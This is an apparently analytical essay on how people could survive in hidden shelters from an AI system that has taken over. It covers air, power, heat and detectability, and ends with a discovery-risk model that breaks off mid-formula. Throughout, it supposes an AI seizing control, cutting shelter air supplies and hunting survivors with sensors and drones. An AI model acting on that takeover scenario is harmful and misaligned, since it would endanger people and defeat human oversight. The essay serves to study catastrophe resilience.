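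Fire is different because ordinary filters do not stop carbon monoxide. Kearny advised people in an earth-covered shelter near a burning house to close the vents for an hour or two, by which time most houses have burned down. Smouldering rubble can be dangerous for longer, and in one large test fire it still gave off more than 1 per cent carbon monoxide after 24 hours. Half that concentration can kill in an hour, according to *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual that the military has since cancelled.

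People in a crowded shelter could not wait that long. Sixty-five cubic feet is about 1,840 litres, and 3 per cent of that is 55 litres. At 20 litres an hour, each person would produce that much carbon dioxide in

55 ÷ 20 = 2.8 hours

Carbon dioxide becomes dangerous first, while oxygen is still at about 17.5 per cent. The official space standard therefore provided just enough air to last while a neighbouring house burned down.

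A shelter with more space per person can stay sealed for longer. The Army manual gives the example of an underground installation with 1,500 cubic feet per person, where carbon dioxide would reach a toxic 4 per cent after 90 hours. The occupants expect rescue after 192 hours, and without equipment to renew the air they would be dead by then. Staying sealed for a year with carbon dioxide at no more than 3 per cent would take about 5,800 cubic metres of air per person, more than two Olympic swimming pools would hold.

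An AI system that had found a shelter could also attack the air supply by burying the intake or pumping exhaust gas into it. Stored oxygen and carbon dioxide absorbers would then keep people alive for days or weeks. This would help if they had another way out or if help was coming. Otherwise, the attacker could wait until the oxygen ran out.

Changes to the whole atmosphere are less likely than they might seem to force people to close a shelter's vents. If an AI system burned every living thing on Earth for fuel, it would use up only about 0.1 per cent of the oxygen in the air and add about 0.03 percentage points of carbon dioxide. People could still breathe the air after filtering out the smoke. Waste heat from growing industry would be a bigger problem. Once the outdoor air was too hot and humid for sweat to evaporate, even Kearny's largest pump could not cool a shelter, and people would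 need refrigeration.

The remaining reason to close the vents is to hide the shelter, since warm exhaust air can reveal it. People might therefore keep it sealed for years even though the air outside was safe to breathe.

### Removing carbon dioxide and making oxygen

*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) works out the needs of a space settlement of 1,000 people. It assumes that each person uses 0.84 kg of oxygen a day and produces about 1 kg of carbon dioxide, slightly more than a person at rest produces.

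The simplest way to remove carbon dioxide is with chemicals that absorb it. Lithium hydroxide, which spacecraft have long used, absorbs a little less than its own weight of the gas. A group of 100 people would need at least 40 tonnes of it a year, or 1,200 tonnes over 30 years, which is more than their food would weigh. Long stays therefore require a reusable material. Submarines pass their air through a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated. The International Space Station uses beds of a porous mineral in much the same way. Both crews must then dispose of the released carbon dioxide.

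A shelter can make oxygen by electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into oxygen and hydrogen. One person's daily oxygen takes just under a litre of water and roughly 5 kilowatt-hours, a constant load of about 0.2 kilowatts. The hydrogen can explode if it builds up, so crews can vent it or react it with the carbon dioxide they have collected to make methane and water. This reaction recovers half of the water used in electrolysis, because the other half of the hydrogen leaves as methane. A shelter with a well could easily replace the missing half-litre per person each day, but it would still have to vent or burn the methane.

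For emergencies, a shelter could keep bottled oxygen or candles that release oxygen as they burn. The candles can explode, and in 2007 an explosion in one killed two sailors on the British submarine HMS *Tireless*.

Moisture is easy to handle as long as people live on stored food. Each person adds a litre or two of water a day to the air, and a cold coil can condense it for reuse. An indoor farm makes moisture harder to handle. Turyshev gives each person 50 square metres of crops, which would release about 225 litres of water a day. Condensing it takes about 2.1 kilowatts per person. In his example, if the condensers stopped, humidity in the growing rooms would rise from 60 to 80 per cent in about seven minutes.

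Machines also need spare capacity to make up for time lost to repairs. Turyshev shows that a machine out of action for ten days in every 35 must process 35 ÷ 25 = 1.4 times the normal flow on the other 25 days. A storage tank can cover a breakdown, but it cannot make up for a machine that is permanently too small.

### Getting rid of the heat

Electricity used in a shelter adds heat to the 100 watts each body gives off. A sealed shelter with stored food might use very roughly 1 kilowatt per person for oxygen, carbon dioxide removal, water, lights, cooking and cooling. A shelter with an indoor farm uses far more. Turyshev's settlement uses 11.8 kilowatts per person, including 6.7 for crop lamps, and his other assumptions about lighting and crop area give 7.3 to 27.2 kilowatts. He notes that his allowances for air and water equipment are not based on measurements of a large habitat.

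Rock carries heat away slowly. For a roughly spherical cavern, once the surrounding rock has stopped warming,

temperature rise = heat ÷ (4π × conductivity × radius)

Suppose the cavern has a radius of 20 metres and lies in rock with a conductivity of 2.5 watts per metre per degree. The body heat of 100 people, 10 kilowatts, would eventually warm it by about 16 °C, which they could tolerate if the rock started out cold. Sealed operation with stored food would bring the total to 110 kilowatts and the rise to about 175 °C, so people could not rely on the rock alone for cooling. The full rise would take many years, but they would have to leave or shut down machines long before then.

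Cooling water can remove much more heat. If it warms by 10 °C on its way through, 2.6 litres a second would remove 110 kilowatts. Removing the 1.2 megawatts of heat from a shelter with an indoor farm would take about 28 litres a second, or 2.4 million litres a day. A river or a large flow of groundwater could supply this, but an ordinary household well could not.

### People who have lived in sealed systems

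Several crews have lived for months or years on recycled air. They all depended on something from outside.

| System | Crew | Long stays | What it recycled or made | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarine | Over 100 | Three months or more | Oxygen and fresh water from the sea | All food, cooling water, maintenance in port |
| BIOS-3, Siberia | 3 | 180 days, 1972–73 | Nearly all air, most water, some food | Dried meat, stored supplies, electricity |
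| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 | Two years, 1991–93 | Water and most food | Oxygen, electricity, cooling |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 4 at a time | 370 days, 2017–18 | All oxygen and water, most food | Some food, electricity, a change of crew |
| International Space Station | Usually 7 | Occupied since 2000 by changing crews | About 98 per cent of water and up to half of oxygen | All food, spare parts, new crews |

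Submarines have by far the longest record of keeping large crews alive. A reactor powers the electrolysis that makes oxygen, and the sea supplies water and takes away heat, carbon dioxide and hydrogen. In March 2025 a British missile submarine returned from a patrol that reportedly lasted 204 days, more than twice as long as a typical patrol in earlier decades. This is good evidence that machines can keep air breathable for many months, but weaker evidence that they could do so for decades, because dockyards overhaul them between patrols.

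BIOS-3 came closer to closed life support, in which equipment or plants regenerate air, water and at least some food from waste. Three people shared 315 cubic metres of steel rooms with wheat, vegetables and, in some experiments, tanks of algae. The facility drew about 400 kilowatts, or more than 130 kilowatts per person, from a nearby hydroelectric station, so the Soviet crew did not have to generate its own power. Modern lamps would need much less power.

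Biosphere 2 was a glass enclosure of more than a hectare containing a farm, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Over 16 months the oxygen in its air fell from 21 to about 14 per cent, which its designers had not expected. The crew became exhausted and short of breath at night, and managers had to pump in oxygen. Microbes in the rich soil were using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but bare concrete was absorbing much of it.

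Over 16 months, Biosphere 2 lost well over 10 tonnes of oxygen, while its crew of eight would have consumed only about three tonnes. A planner who counted only the people would have missed most of the loss. In a shelter, rusting steel, curing concrete and compost could all use oxygen, and the only way to find out how much would be to seal the shelter and measure. Biosphere 2 held so much air that its crew had 16 months to notice the problem, but in a cramped shelter the same kind of mistake could become dangerous in days.

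Lunar Palace 1 had the best results. Turyshev cites its report of 98.2 per cent material closure (the share of materials the system regenerated), with complete recovery of oxygen and the water people used. Two groups of four volunteers took turns inside, so nobody stayed longer than 200 days at a stretch. The experiment shows that the biology can work for four people at a time, far fewer than in the 100-person shelters considered here, but not that a crew could keep the lamps and pumps running for 30 years without a supplier.

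The International Space Station passed 25 years of continuous occupation in November 2025, but cargo ships have brought it food and replacement parts throughout, and its crews can leave in hours. Turyshev concludes that a good harvest or a high recycling rate should not be enough to approve more residents. He wants repeated runs on a full diet in which the system breaks down and recovers. He says nobody can yet give a date when a settlement could survive on its own.

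His equipment figures are also a reason not to build a farm too soon. He assumes that crop equipment and power hardware last about 20 years and cooling systems about 25, so each person needs 0.38 tonnes of replacements per year. For 100 people over 30 years, that is about 1,140 tonnes, compared with roughly 820 tonnes for a stored diet. He chose these lifetimes for a space settlement, and equipment on Earth could be simpler. Even so, a group planning for 30 years or less might do better to store food and keep a small farm for vitamins and practice.

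### How much energy a shelter needs

Power needs depend mainly on whether people can open the vents and whether they grow food under lamps. A diesel generator produces about 3.3 kilowatt-hours per litre of fuel, so these needs can be compared in litres of fuel. The first row includes a little electricity for lights, a well pump and a radio.

| Way of living | Power per person | Diesel per person per year | Diesel for 100 people over 30 years |
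|---|---|---|---|
| Open vents, stored food | 0.1 kW | 270 litres | 0.8 million litres |
| Sealed, stored food | 1 kW | 2,700 litres | 8 million litres |
| Sealed, food grown under lamps | 11.8 kW | 31,000 litres | 94 million litres |

The lamps for growing food would alone use roughly 13,000 to 27,000 litres of fuel a year per person, at 5 to 10 kilowatts each. A road tanker carries about 30,000 litres, so each person would need a full tanker every year or two.

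No power source avoids both resupply and contact with the surface.

| Source | What people must replace | What is likely to fail first | What must reach the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | The charge, and the cells every 10 to 20 years | Cells and control electronics | Heat, and a cable if the charger is outside |
| Diesel | Fuel, oil and filters | Stale fuel, injectors and seals | Air intake, hot exhaust and heat |
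| Hydropower | Bearings and seals | Blocked screens, worn bearings | Water intake and outlet |
| Geothermal | Pump parts and working fluid | Well pumps, or pipes clogged with minerals | Heat, and usually the wellheads |
| Solar | Inverters and storage batteries | Inverters and storage batteries | The panels |
| Small reactor | Specialist parts, and fuel after some years | Pumps, valves, seals and controls | Heat |

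### Batteries and diesel

Batteries are quiet and use no air, but they hold little energy for their weight. At the 0.25 kilowatt-hours per kilogram that Turyshev uses, a sealed shelter where 100 people live on stored food would need 67 tonnes of batteries for a week and about 3,500 tonnes for a year. Batteries are therefore best for covering a night, a repair or a few days when another source has to stop.

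Diesel provides about 16 times as much electricity per kilogram, and mechanics everywhere know how to repair the engines. But untreated fuel can go bad within a year or so. Filtering and additives can keep it usable for several years, but can't be relied on to preserve it for 30. A diesel engine also uses air that people need. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers allows 4 to 7 cubic feet a minute for each kilowatt, more than the minimum for one person. An engine running on the air inside a sealed shelter would soon make that air unbreathable, so it needs its own intake and exhaust. It would have to stop whenever those were closed, which is when the people inside would most need electricity to make oxygen.

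### Water, hot rock and sunlight

A stream can power a shelter for as long as it flows. The power in watts is about

9.8 × flow in litres per second × drop in metres × efficiency

With a drop of 50 metres and an efficiency of 75 per cent, a water turbine needs about 270 litres a second to produce 100 kilowatts. The same water could carry away all the heat from a sealed shelter on stored food while warming by about 0.1 °C. Powering an indoor farm for 100 people would take about 3,200 litres a second, the flow of a small river. Good turbines can run for 50 years or more, and a workshop can make many of their parts. Droughts, floods, ice and upstream diversions are harder to deal with. An AI system that dammed the river for its own industry could cut off the shelter's power without having detected the shelter.

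Geothermal power does not depend on weather, but few places have hot water close to the surface. In most others, people would have to drill several kilometres down. At Chena Hot Springs in Alaska, a plant has made electricity since 2006 from water at only about 74 °C. About 8 per cent of the heat it takes in becomes electricity. A similar plant producing 100 kilowatts would have to shed more than 1,000 kilowatts of waste heat, so it would need a cold stream as well as a hot well.

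Solar panels have no moving parts and lose only about half a per cent of their output each year, so after 30 years they might still produce 86 per cent of their original output. The electronics that convert their current usually last 10 to 15 years. Averaged over nights and seasons, a square metre of panel yields roughly 35 watts in a fairly sunny place. A sealed shelter for 100 people would need about 2,900 square metres of panels if they ate stored food, and about 3.4 hectares if they grew their food indoors. Anyone with that much sunlit land could feed more people by planting some of it. Panels make more sense for a ventilated shelter, which uses 10 kilowatts and would need about 290 square metres, plus batteries for the night.

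### Small reactors

Nuclear fuel is the only energy store compact enough to power an indoor farm for decades. A reactor supplying 1.2 megawatts for 30 years would split less than 50 kg of uranium, while a generator would burn 94 million litres of diesel. The reactor would contain considerably more uranium, because it cannot use all of its fuel. It would also give off two or three times as much heat as electricity.

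Companies are developing microreactors, which are built in factories and typically produce 1 to 20 megawatts of electricity. Many designs would run for several years before refuelling, and some for ten or more. In 2025, workers began making the core of the Pentagon's Project Pele, a transportable reactor of 1 to 5 megawatts. The same year, the US Department of Energy selected 11 projects for a pilot programme and set a target of at least three test reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. That is an early step, because it takes years of running at full power to learn how long the pumps, valves and seals will last, and no reactor of this new generation has run that long.

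The history of older small reactors gives little reason to think that one could run unattended for decades. The US Navy ran a 1.8-megawatt reactor at McMurdo Station in Antarctica from 1962 to save on diesel shipments, but shut it down after ten years because of cracks and leaking water. In 1960, the Army started up a reactor of similar size at Camp Century, a base for up to 200 people in tunnels under the Greenland ice sheet. The moving ice slowly squeezed the tunnels, and the Army shut down and removed the reactor after less than three years. Both reactors had trained crews, spare parts from the United States and backup diesel generators.

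## How a hidden shelter can be found

People hiding from an AI system that was searching for them would have to keep their shelter secret for the whole stay. Anything detectable from outside, such as warm exhaust air or a radio signal, could lead the system to them. Public fallout shelters did not need to be secret, because signs, open doors and radio calls did not raise the radiation outside.

Most public research on finding hidden shelters comes from American efforts to locate other countries' bunkers. In *Characterization of Underground Facilities*, Happer, Cornwall and colleagues (1999) compared the main methods for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They repeated the field's common saying that there are "no silver bullets", because each piece of evidence is ambiguous on its own. But they were writing for searchers whom a foreign government kept away from the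 site, whereas an AI system in control could send machines to inspect or drill wherever it suspected a shelter.

### Evidence from before anyone moves in

Digging out a cavern with a radius of 20 metres produces about 33,500 cubic metres of rock. Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock, so trucks carrying 10 cubic metres each would need about 5,000 trips. An access tunnel to a depth of 100 metres, four metres wide and dropping one metre in every seven, would add about 1,300 trips.

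Aerial and satellite images can show the spoil heaps, new roads and entrances. Happer and colleagues thought searchers would learn more by comparing images from before and after construction. Radar can also reveal tunnelling in soil by detecting the ground as it slowly sinks into the small gap that digging leaves around a tunnel. Above one English tunnel, 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres down, the surface sank 2.2 cm in 23 days and 8 cm in 504 days. Radar could measure this sinking, but the measurements would not show whether the tunnel was a shelter or something else, such as a sewer.

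Archives of such images are now much larger than in 1999. European radar satellites have covered most of the world's land every week or two since 2014, and the American company Planet has photographed nearly all of it about once a day since 2017. An AI system could search pictures taken years before its takeover, along with building permits, bank payments and delivery records. People who became careful only on the day of the takeover could not hide an order for concrete placed five years earlier. Using an old mine or a natural cave would avoid most of the digging, but many of these are on maps.

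Builders and suppliers also know where a shelter is. The US government kept the Greenbrier bunker secret for about 30 years by building it under a new hotel wing, until a journalist exposed it in 1992. Beckstead suggests that other bunkers may still be missing from the public record. Governments can swear workers to secrecy and disguise the spending, but a private group would find this much harder.

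### What sensors can detect

Once people are living in a shelter, searchers can look for its machines as well as its entrances. The table shows what searchers can learn from the main methods and how depth affects them.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial and satellite images | Entrances, vents, roads and spoil | What the rooms are for | Entrances stay visible, and there is more spoil |
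| Radar measurements of sinking ground | Recent tunnelling in soil | Whether the tunnel is a shelter | Weaker, especially in hard rock |
| Power-line sensors | A grid connection and when people use electricity | Anything about a shelter with its own power | Little, because the line leads to the site |
| Vibration sensors | Running machines and their rough position | Whether people are there if the machines are off | Weaker, but hard rock carries vibration well |
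| Magnetic sensors | Running electrical machinery | What well-shielded machinery is doing | Much weaker |
| Gravity sensors | A large empty space | Whether it is a shelter or a natural cave | Much weaker |
| Heat sensors | Warm vents, water outlets or ground | Whether people caused the warmth | Hides warm ground, but not vents or outlets |
| Radio direction finding | The position of a transmitter | The position of people who only listen | Moves the signal to an antenna at the surface |

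A connection to the electricity grid is one of the easiest clues to follow. Happer and colleagues describe airborne sensors that could detect power lines up to 40 km away, or buried as deep as 100 metres. By monitoring the current, searchers could learn when people were active and what kinds of equipment they were running. A group with its own generator avoids this, but searchers might detect the generator's vibrations.

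A vibration sensor has to be within about 20 to 60 metres of a machine in soil, or 200 to 600 metres in solid rock, to record the higher frequencies that best locate it. Searchers need at least three sensors to fix its position. Happer and colleagues give a formula in which the strength of the vibration, before the ground absorbs any of it, is inversely proportional to distance and proportional to the square root of the machine's power. Rubber mounts that cut the vibration energy entering the rock to a hundredth would therefore help about as much as being ten times farther away, and would cost less than digging.

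Magnetic fields fade faster, usually with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the field. Searchers also have to distinguish that field from the magnetic noise of lightning. Happer and colleagues thought searchers might detect unshielded machinery from a kilometre away but considered the prospects uncertain.

Gravity sensors can detect an empty space even when everything in it is switched off, because the missing rock slightly weakens the pull of gravity above it. Happer and colleagues estimate that an aircraft flying 100 metres up could detect a tunnel with a radius of five metres at a depth of 45 metres. The same equipment could detect a roughly spherical cavern from about ten times its radius away, or 200 metres for a cavern with a radius of 20 metres. However, natural variations in the rock would cause many false alarms.

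Warm air from a vent makes the scenery behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that, for an observer three kilometres away using a lens only 6 cm across, distant hills would appear to move by 110 times the smallest shift the lens could show. They overestimated how strongly air bends light. A corrected figure is nearer 20, but the shimmer would still be easy to see. From directly overhead it would be very hard to see, because the ground is only a few metres behind the warm air. A heat camera on a drone could still pick out the vent itself, especially on a cold night.

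Radio signals are easier to control, because a group that listens without transmitting gives searchers almost nothing to detect. The group still needs an antenna near the surface, since rock blocks most radio waves. A lack of communications can also look suspicious. American analysts who found Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan noticed that such a large house had no telephone or internet connection and that its residents burned their rubbish.

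### What depth cannot hide

Depth is very good at hiding heat that escapes through the rock. Once the rock has finished warming, the heat reaching each square metre of ground directly above a small shelter is about

heat ÷ (2π × depth²)

If 10 kilowatts, the body heat of 100 people, escaped this way from a depth of 10 metres, the ground above would receive about 16 watts per square metre and might warm by 1 or 2 °C. From a depth of 100 metres, it would receive 0.16 watts per square metre and might warm by about a hundredth of a degree. The heat would also take a century or more to reach the surface, compared with a few years from 10 metres.

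People cannot rely on rock to cool machinery for a long stay, so most of the heat has to leave in air or water. The same amount of heat reaches the surface however deep the shelter is, though a longer pipe gives the group more choice about where it comes out. A large river is the best place. The 110 kilowatts from a sealed shelter for 100 people would warm a stream flowing at 10 litres a second by 2.6 °C, which a thermal camera could easily detect, but would warm a river flowing at 1,000 litres a second by less than 0.03 °C.

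Entrances are just as hard to hide. The National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) says many underground command centres and missile tunnels are 100 to 400 metres deep. One of its examples lies under 400 to 700 metres of rock, which protects the rooms from bombs, but a searcher could still find its two horizontal entrances, seven and nine metres wide, or its vertical shaft.

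Finding an entrance does not reveal where the rooms are. A specialist quoted in Marine Corps Times' *tunnel warfare will test the air forces ability to spy and bomb* (2019) calls the layout under a mountain "really a best guess". According to the same article, an attacker does not always need to destroy the whole structure. Blocking the entrances and vents could be enough, unless the occupants had another exit that the searchers had not found.

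### Sealing the shelter makes more heat

Closing a shelter's vents removes the warm exhaust air that could reveal it, but sealed operation produces more heat. For 100 people living on stored food, it raises the heat from about 20 kilowatts to 110. Growing food under lamps raises it to about 1.2 megawatts. The shelter then releases a much larger flow of warm water and needs more machines that vibrate, which could also reveal it.

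Sealing still makes sense if a river can carry the heat away, or for a few hours while searchers are nearby. During those hours, people can close the vents, switch off the machines and breathe the air already in the rooms. To do this in time, they need a way to know that searchers are coming.

More people increase nearly every signature, since each needs air, food and water and gives off heat. Longer stays mean more repairs and probably more trips outside. If each trip has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the shelter, one trip a month for 30 years gives about a 30 per cent chance of discovery, and one a week gives a 79 per cent chance. A group can reduce these trips by storing more food, but it then needs more deliveries before it hides and has to dig a larger room.

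### How often searchers succeed

The longest public record of a search for tunnels comes from Korea. Between 1974 and 1990, hundreds of South Korean and American personnel used drills, vibration sensors and aerial photographs to look for tunnels that North Korea had dug under the border zone, and they found four. North Korea had held artillery practice nearby to hide the sound of blasting. Happer and colleagues credit defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck for most of the searchers' success, and say underground structures are very hard to find below 30 metres, even with years of effort and access to the ground above.

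Defectors said that North Korea had completed about a dozen tunnels by the 1970s. If that is right, and the total includes the four that were discovered, searchers found a third of the tunnels in 16 years. Each tunnel then had about a 2.5 per cent chance of being found in a given year. A shelter with the same discovery rate would have about a 47 per cent chance of staying hidden for 30 years. This is a very rough guide, because nobody outside North Korea knows how many tunnels there were. The searchers also had only a narrow strip of land to watch and knew roughly what they were looking for.

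The National Research Council reports that American intelligence agencies knew of about 10,000 hardened or buried military targets in the territory of possible adversaries, about 2,000 of them with a major strategic function. The number of known strategic sites was growing by about 10 per cent a year, or roughly 200 sites, mostly because the agencies were discovering sites that already existed. Nobody knew how many were still hidden, so the share of hidden sites found each year can't be calculated.

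False alarms make a wide search harder. Suppose a sensor wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 square kilometres of the Earth's land. The system would have about 149,000 places to check, perhaps to find a few dozen shelters. If a second method had the same error rate but its errors were unrelated to the first's, only about 149 places would be wrongly flagged by both. Combining methods is much more useful than slightly improving one.

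### The families in the caves

People have hidden underground from human enemies trying to kill them. On 12 October 1942, the Stermer family and nearly two dozen other Jews from Korolowka, in what is now western Ukraine, fled to a cave called Verteba to escape the German occupation. This account comes from Aish, a Jewish website, and is based on interviews with survivors about 60 years later and the memoir of Esther Stermer, the mother of the family.

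Verteba was a poor hiding place, a known tourist cave with bad ventilation and no dependable water. Three of the men had permission to collect scrap metal, which let them move about openly and buy food on the black market. They drove wagons through deep snow week after week to bring flour, potatoes, fuel and water to the cave. The group also spent four weeks digging a second exit.

The Gestapo, the German secret police, raided the cave in early spring 1943. It is unclear what gave the group away, but the wagon trips and the cave's popularity probably made them easier to find. The police caught eight people. Six of them escaped, and the other two, a woman and her nine-year-old son, were shot. Most of the rest got out through the new exit while the police searched the ground nearby with dogs.

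A friendly forester then told the eldest Stermer son about a sinkhole where farmers dumped dead livestock. The sinkhole led to an unexplored cave, now known as Priest's Grotto, with an underground lake and a chamber where smoke from a cooking fire could escape. On 5 May 1943, 38 people moved in with enough supplies for about two weeks, roughly as long as the stock in an American fallout shelter would last.

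The group hiding in the cave survived by going out at night. On the first trip, the men ran about 300 metres to a wood and cut down 20 large trees with axes and saws. They made so much noise that one of them still remembered it with alarm in old age. The group lived on scavenged food, according to The Forward's *The Brave Jewish Woman Who Helped 37 Souls Survive The Holocaust*. Atlas Obscura's *Priest's Grotto* describes how they saved fuel by lighting the cave only long enough to cook. Some villagers found the cave and blocked the entrance with earth, so the men had to dig another way out.

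Accounts differ on how long the families spent underground. Most give 344 days for Priest's Grotto, which fits an arrival on 5 May 1943 and a departure in mid-April 1944, after the Soviet army had retaken the area. The Christian Science Monitor's *Holocaust Day* gives 511 days for the two caves together, which leaves 167 for Verteba and also fits the dates. Jewish Standard's *The secrets of the Priest’s Grotto* gives more than 500 days for Priest's Grotto alone, apparently by counting the time in both caves. Aish says none of the women left Priest's Grotto during the 344 days, but Wolfisz, in *344 Days Underground*, reports that Etcia Goldberg, a widow, went out with the men to find supplies.

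These families are famous because they survived. Others who hid in the same caves were caught and killed, according to JewishGen's *Priest's Grotto*, so we cannot infer from the survivors' story how often hiding in a cave worked.

### Would the same methods work against an AI system?

Some of what helped the families would also help people hiding from an AI system. They chose an unremarkable place with water inside, and they had learned from Verteba to plan for ventilation. A second exit saved most of them when searchers found the first cave. Like any group without a very large store of food, they also faced the risk that people who left to find food could lead searchers back to everyone else.

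But the families took their food from a countryside where people still farmed. If an AI system had killed or moved the farmers, there would be no potatoes to dig up and no black market. Anyone walking across the fields would also stand out more than in 1943, when a man with a sack could pass for a local. Darkness protected the men on their night trips, but a drone with a heat camera could detect a warm body on cold ground from hundreds of metres away, and a fleet of drones could watch the same fields every night.

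German forces also had a war to fight, and they lost the area within 18 months of the families going into hiding. An AI system in full control would face no advancing army, so it could use methods that Happer and colleagues thought impractical. For solid rock, they recommend placing vibration sensors 400 to 1,200 metres apart. If all the Earth's land were rock, covering it would take about 100 million to 930 million sensors. Factories already make more than a billion smartphones a year, so an industry the size of today's could make that many sensors. Soil would need about 100 times as many for the same area.

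An aerial gravity survey would be easier still. With flight lines 100 metres apart, 1,000 drones flying continuously at 200 km an hour could cover all the Earth's land in about ten months. The survey would miss small or deep shelters, and false alarms would need checking. Other methods would take a lot of work even for a very large industry. Happer and colleagues describe finding tunnels by sending low-frequency electromagnetic waves into the ground and recording the response every four metres. This method takes 62,500 readings per square kilometre, and wire mesh laid just below the surface would defeat it.

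The risk from informers is harder to compare. The families depended on people who knew about them and kept quiet, and were in danger from others who talked. An AI system that ruled a human population could offer rewards for information. If it had killed nearly everyone, a hidden group would face no informers but would also have no one like the forester to help it.

A system that made little effort to find survivors might never use most of these sensors. The evidence from Korea and Ukraine gives some reason to think that a well-hidden group could last for months or years against a limited search, but little reason to expect it to last decades against a determined one.

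### Spreading out, islands and submarines

Because a bunker's machines can reveal it, some people who discuss AI risk suggest living in small, scattered groups with almost no technology. Such groups would need no vents, generators or deliveries. If each of ten groups had a 47 per cent chance of staying hidden for 30 years, and finding one did not help the system find the others, the chance that at least one stayed hidden would be 99.8 per cent. Each person's own chance of staying hidden would still be 47 per cent.

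Even small groups leave traces, and the need for food can expose them. In 1978, Soviet geologists found the Lykovs, a religious family who had lived alone in the Siberian forest for about 40 years, after seeing their garden from a helicopter. On Guam, the Japanese soldier Shoichi Yokoi hid for nearly 28 years, much of that time in a burrow he had dug, until two local men caught him in 1972 while he was tending his fish traps. These cases show that people with simple tools can stay hidden in rough country for decades, but nobody was searching for them intensively for most of that time.

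Isolated peoples already have the skills that such groups would need. However, outsiders know roughly where most of them live, and Beckstead notes that these "uncontacted" peoples have had some contact. He also says they are vulnerable to diseases that most other people can resist, and that someone determined to kill everyone could spray a disease on them from the air. Outsiders who fled to live with them might infect them by accident.

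Islands are often proposed as refuges from other catastrophes. Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019), thought they were especially useful against disease but warned about tsunamis and infections carried by birds. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2020) ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, with Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. They wanted places that could close their borders and preserve a technological society, so they favoured countries with plenty of people, food and energy.

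Those strengths could help during a war or while governments were still fighting an AI system, but they would not hide anyone. Every sizeable island is now on the map, and people on a small one are surrounded by sea and have nowhere to go. A system that examined 1,000 square kilometres of land a day would take about seven minutes to cover Pitcairn, where the *Bounty* mutineers hid for years.

Submarines are far better hidden. The sea absorbs their heat and blocks most radio waves, and navies have spent decades making their machinery quiet. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green proposed adapting nuclear submarines as refuges. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, according to Beckstead. If a third of them were at sea with at least 100 people each, about 2,000 people would have some protection from the first day. They would still have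 to return to port for food, where they would be easy to find.

### If the whole environment changes

A change to the whole environment would undo much of the benefit of spreading out. Ten scattered groups are safer than one only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the system's industry makes all open land uninhabitable within 30 years. The chance that at least one of the ten groups survives then falls from 99.8 per cent to about 50 per cent, and it would still be about 50 per cent with 1,000 groups. Isolated peoples and islanders would be in the same position, because they all need outdoor air cool enough to live in and land or sea that produces food.

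Submarine crews could breathe for longer, but they would have nowhere to restock. A refuge that could sustain itself would need closed life support and the power to run it, which would make it one of the hardest kinds of shelter to hide.

If the system was not looking for anyone, having a detectable shelter might not matter, and a group could run as many lamps and pumps as it wanted. Against a system that hunted people, a few families with hand tools in a remote forest might last longer than 100 people with a reactor. The two plans need different sites and equipment, so a group that had prepared for one could not easily switch to the other.

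## When, if ever, it would be safe to come out

People in a fallout shelter could measure the radiation outside and leave once it was low enough. Their total dose was also limited, even if they never came out. In a shelter with a protection factor of 40, where the one-hour rate outside was 1,000 R per hour, it would be at most 125 R under the decay law (5 × 1,000 ÷ 40). For people hiding from an AI system, the total risk may keep growing for as long as they hide, because searchers could be as likely to find them in the thirtieth year as in the first.

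### How the risk adds up

Suppose searchers have the same chance of finding a shelter every year. If d is this discovery rate, the chance that the group stays hidden for T years is

e^(−d × T)

where e is about 2.718. At 5 per cent a year, a group has a 61 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 22 per cent chance of staying hidden for 30. If it does last 30 years, its chance of lasting another ten is still 61 per cent. Waiting has made it no safer, and it has less food.

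The discovery rate could also change over time. The table gives the chance of staying hidden under four invented assumptions.

| Discovery rate | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5% a year | 95% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| Stays at 1% a year | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| Starts at 5% and halves every five years | 95% | 76% | 70% | 70% |
| Starts at 1% and doubles every seven years | 99% | 84% | 15% | Practically 0 |

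Only the falling rate behaves like fallout. Its total over all future years is about 0.36, so the chance of staying hidden levels off at e^(−0.36), or 70 per cent. The rate could fall like this if a system scaled back its search for people once its control was secure. But it has to fall quickly enough. If it halved between year 10 and year 20, halved again by year 40, and so on, the total would grow without limit and searchers would eventually find almost every group.

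The rate could rise if the system kept building sensors or spreading its industry across the land. In the last row of the table, it takes about 16 years to pass 5 per cent a year. A group that expected this would have reason to make any planned move in the first few years.

### What a long quiet period tells people

A group would not know its own discovery rate, but it could learn something about it from staying hidden. If 100 shelters had a rate of 1 per cent a year and another 100 had a rate of 20 per cent, about 90 of the first 100 and 14 of the second would still be hidden after ten years. A group that had initially thought the two rates equally likely could then be about 87 per cent confident that it had the lower one. Its best estimate of its discovery rate would fall from 10.5 to about 3.5 per cent a year, even though nothing outside had changed.

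The group would learn much less from the same ten years about whether the system was still there, especially in a well-hidden shelter. Suppose they thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the system had already stopped working when the ten years began. If searchers found only 1 per cent of such shelters a year, ten years without being found would be likely whether or not the system still worked, and the group's estimate would rise only to about 22 per cent. If searchers found 20 per cent a year, it would rise to about 65 per cent.

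Quiet is even weaker evidence of safety if searchers work through the land in order. A system that took 400 years to examine all the Earth's land once might search elsewhere for generations before reaching a group's valley.

### A simple model of outlasting the danger

Waiting can also work if the danger ends. The machines might break down, people elsewhere might defeat the system, or it might give up control. Let r be the chance per year that the danger ends. The group outlasts the danger if this happens before searchers find the shelter and before the supplies run out.

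At any time t, the chance that the danger has not ended and searchers have not found the shelter is e^(−(r + d) × t). Multiplying this by r and adding up the results from the start until the supplies run out at time T gives

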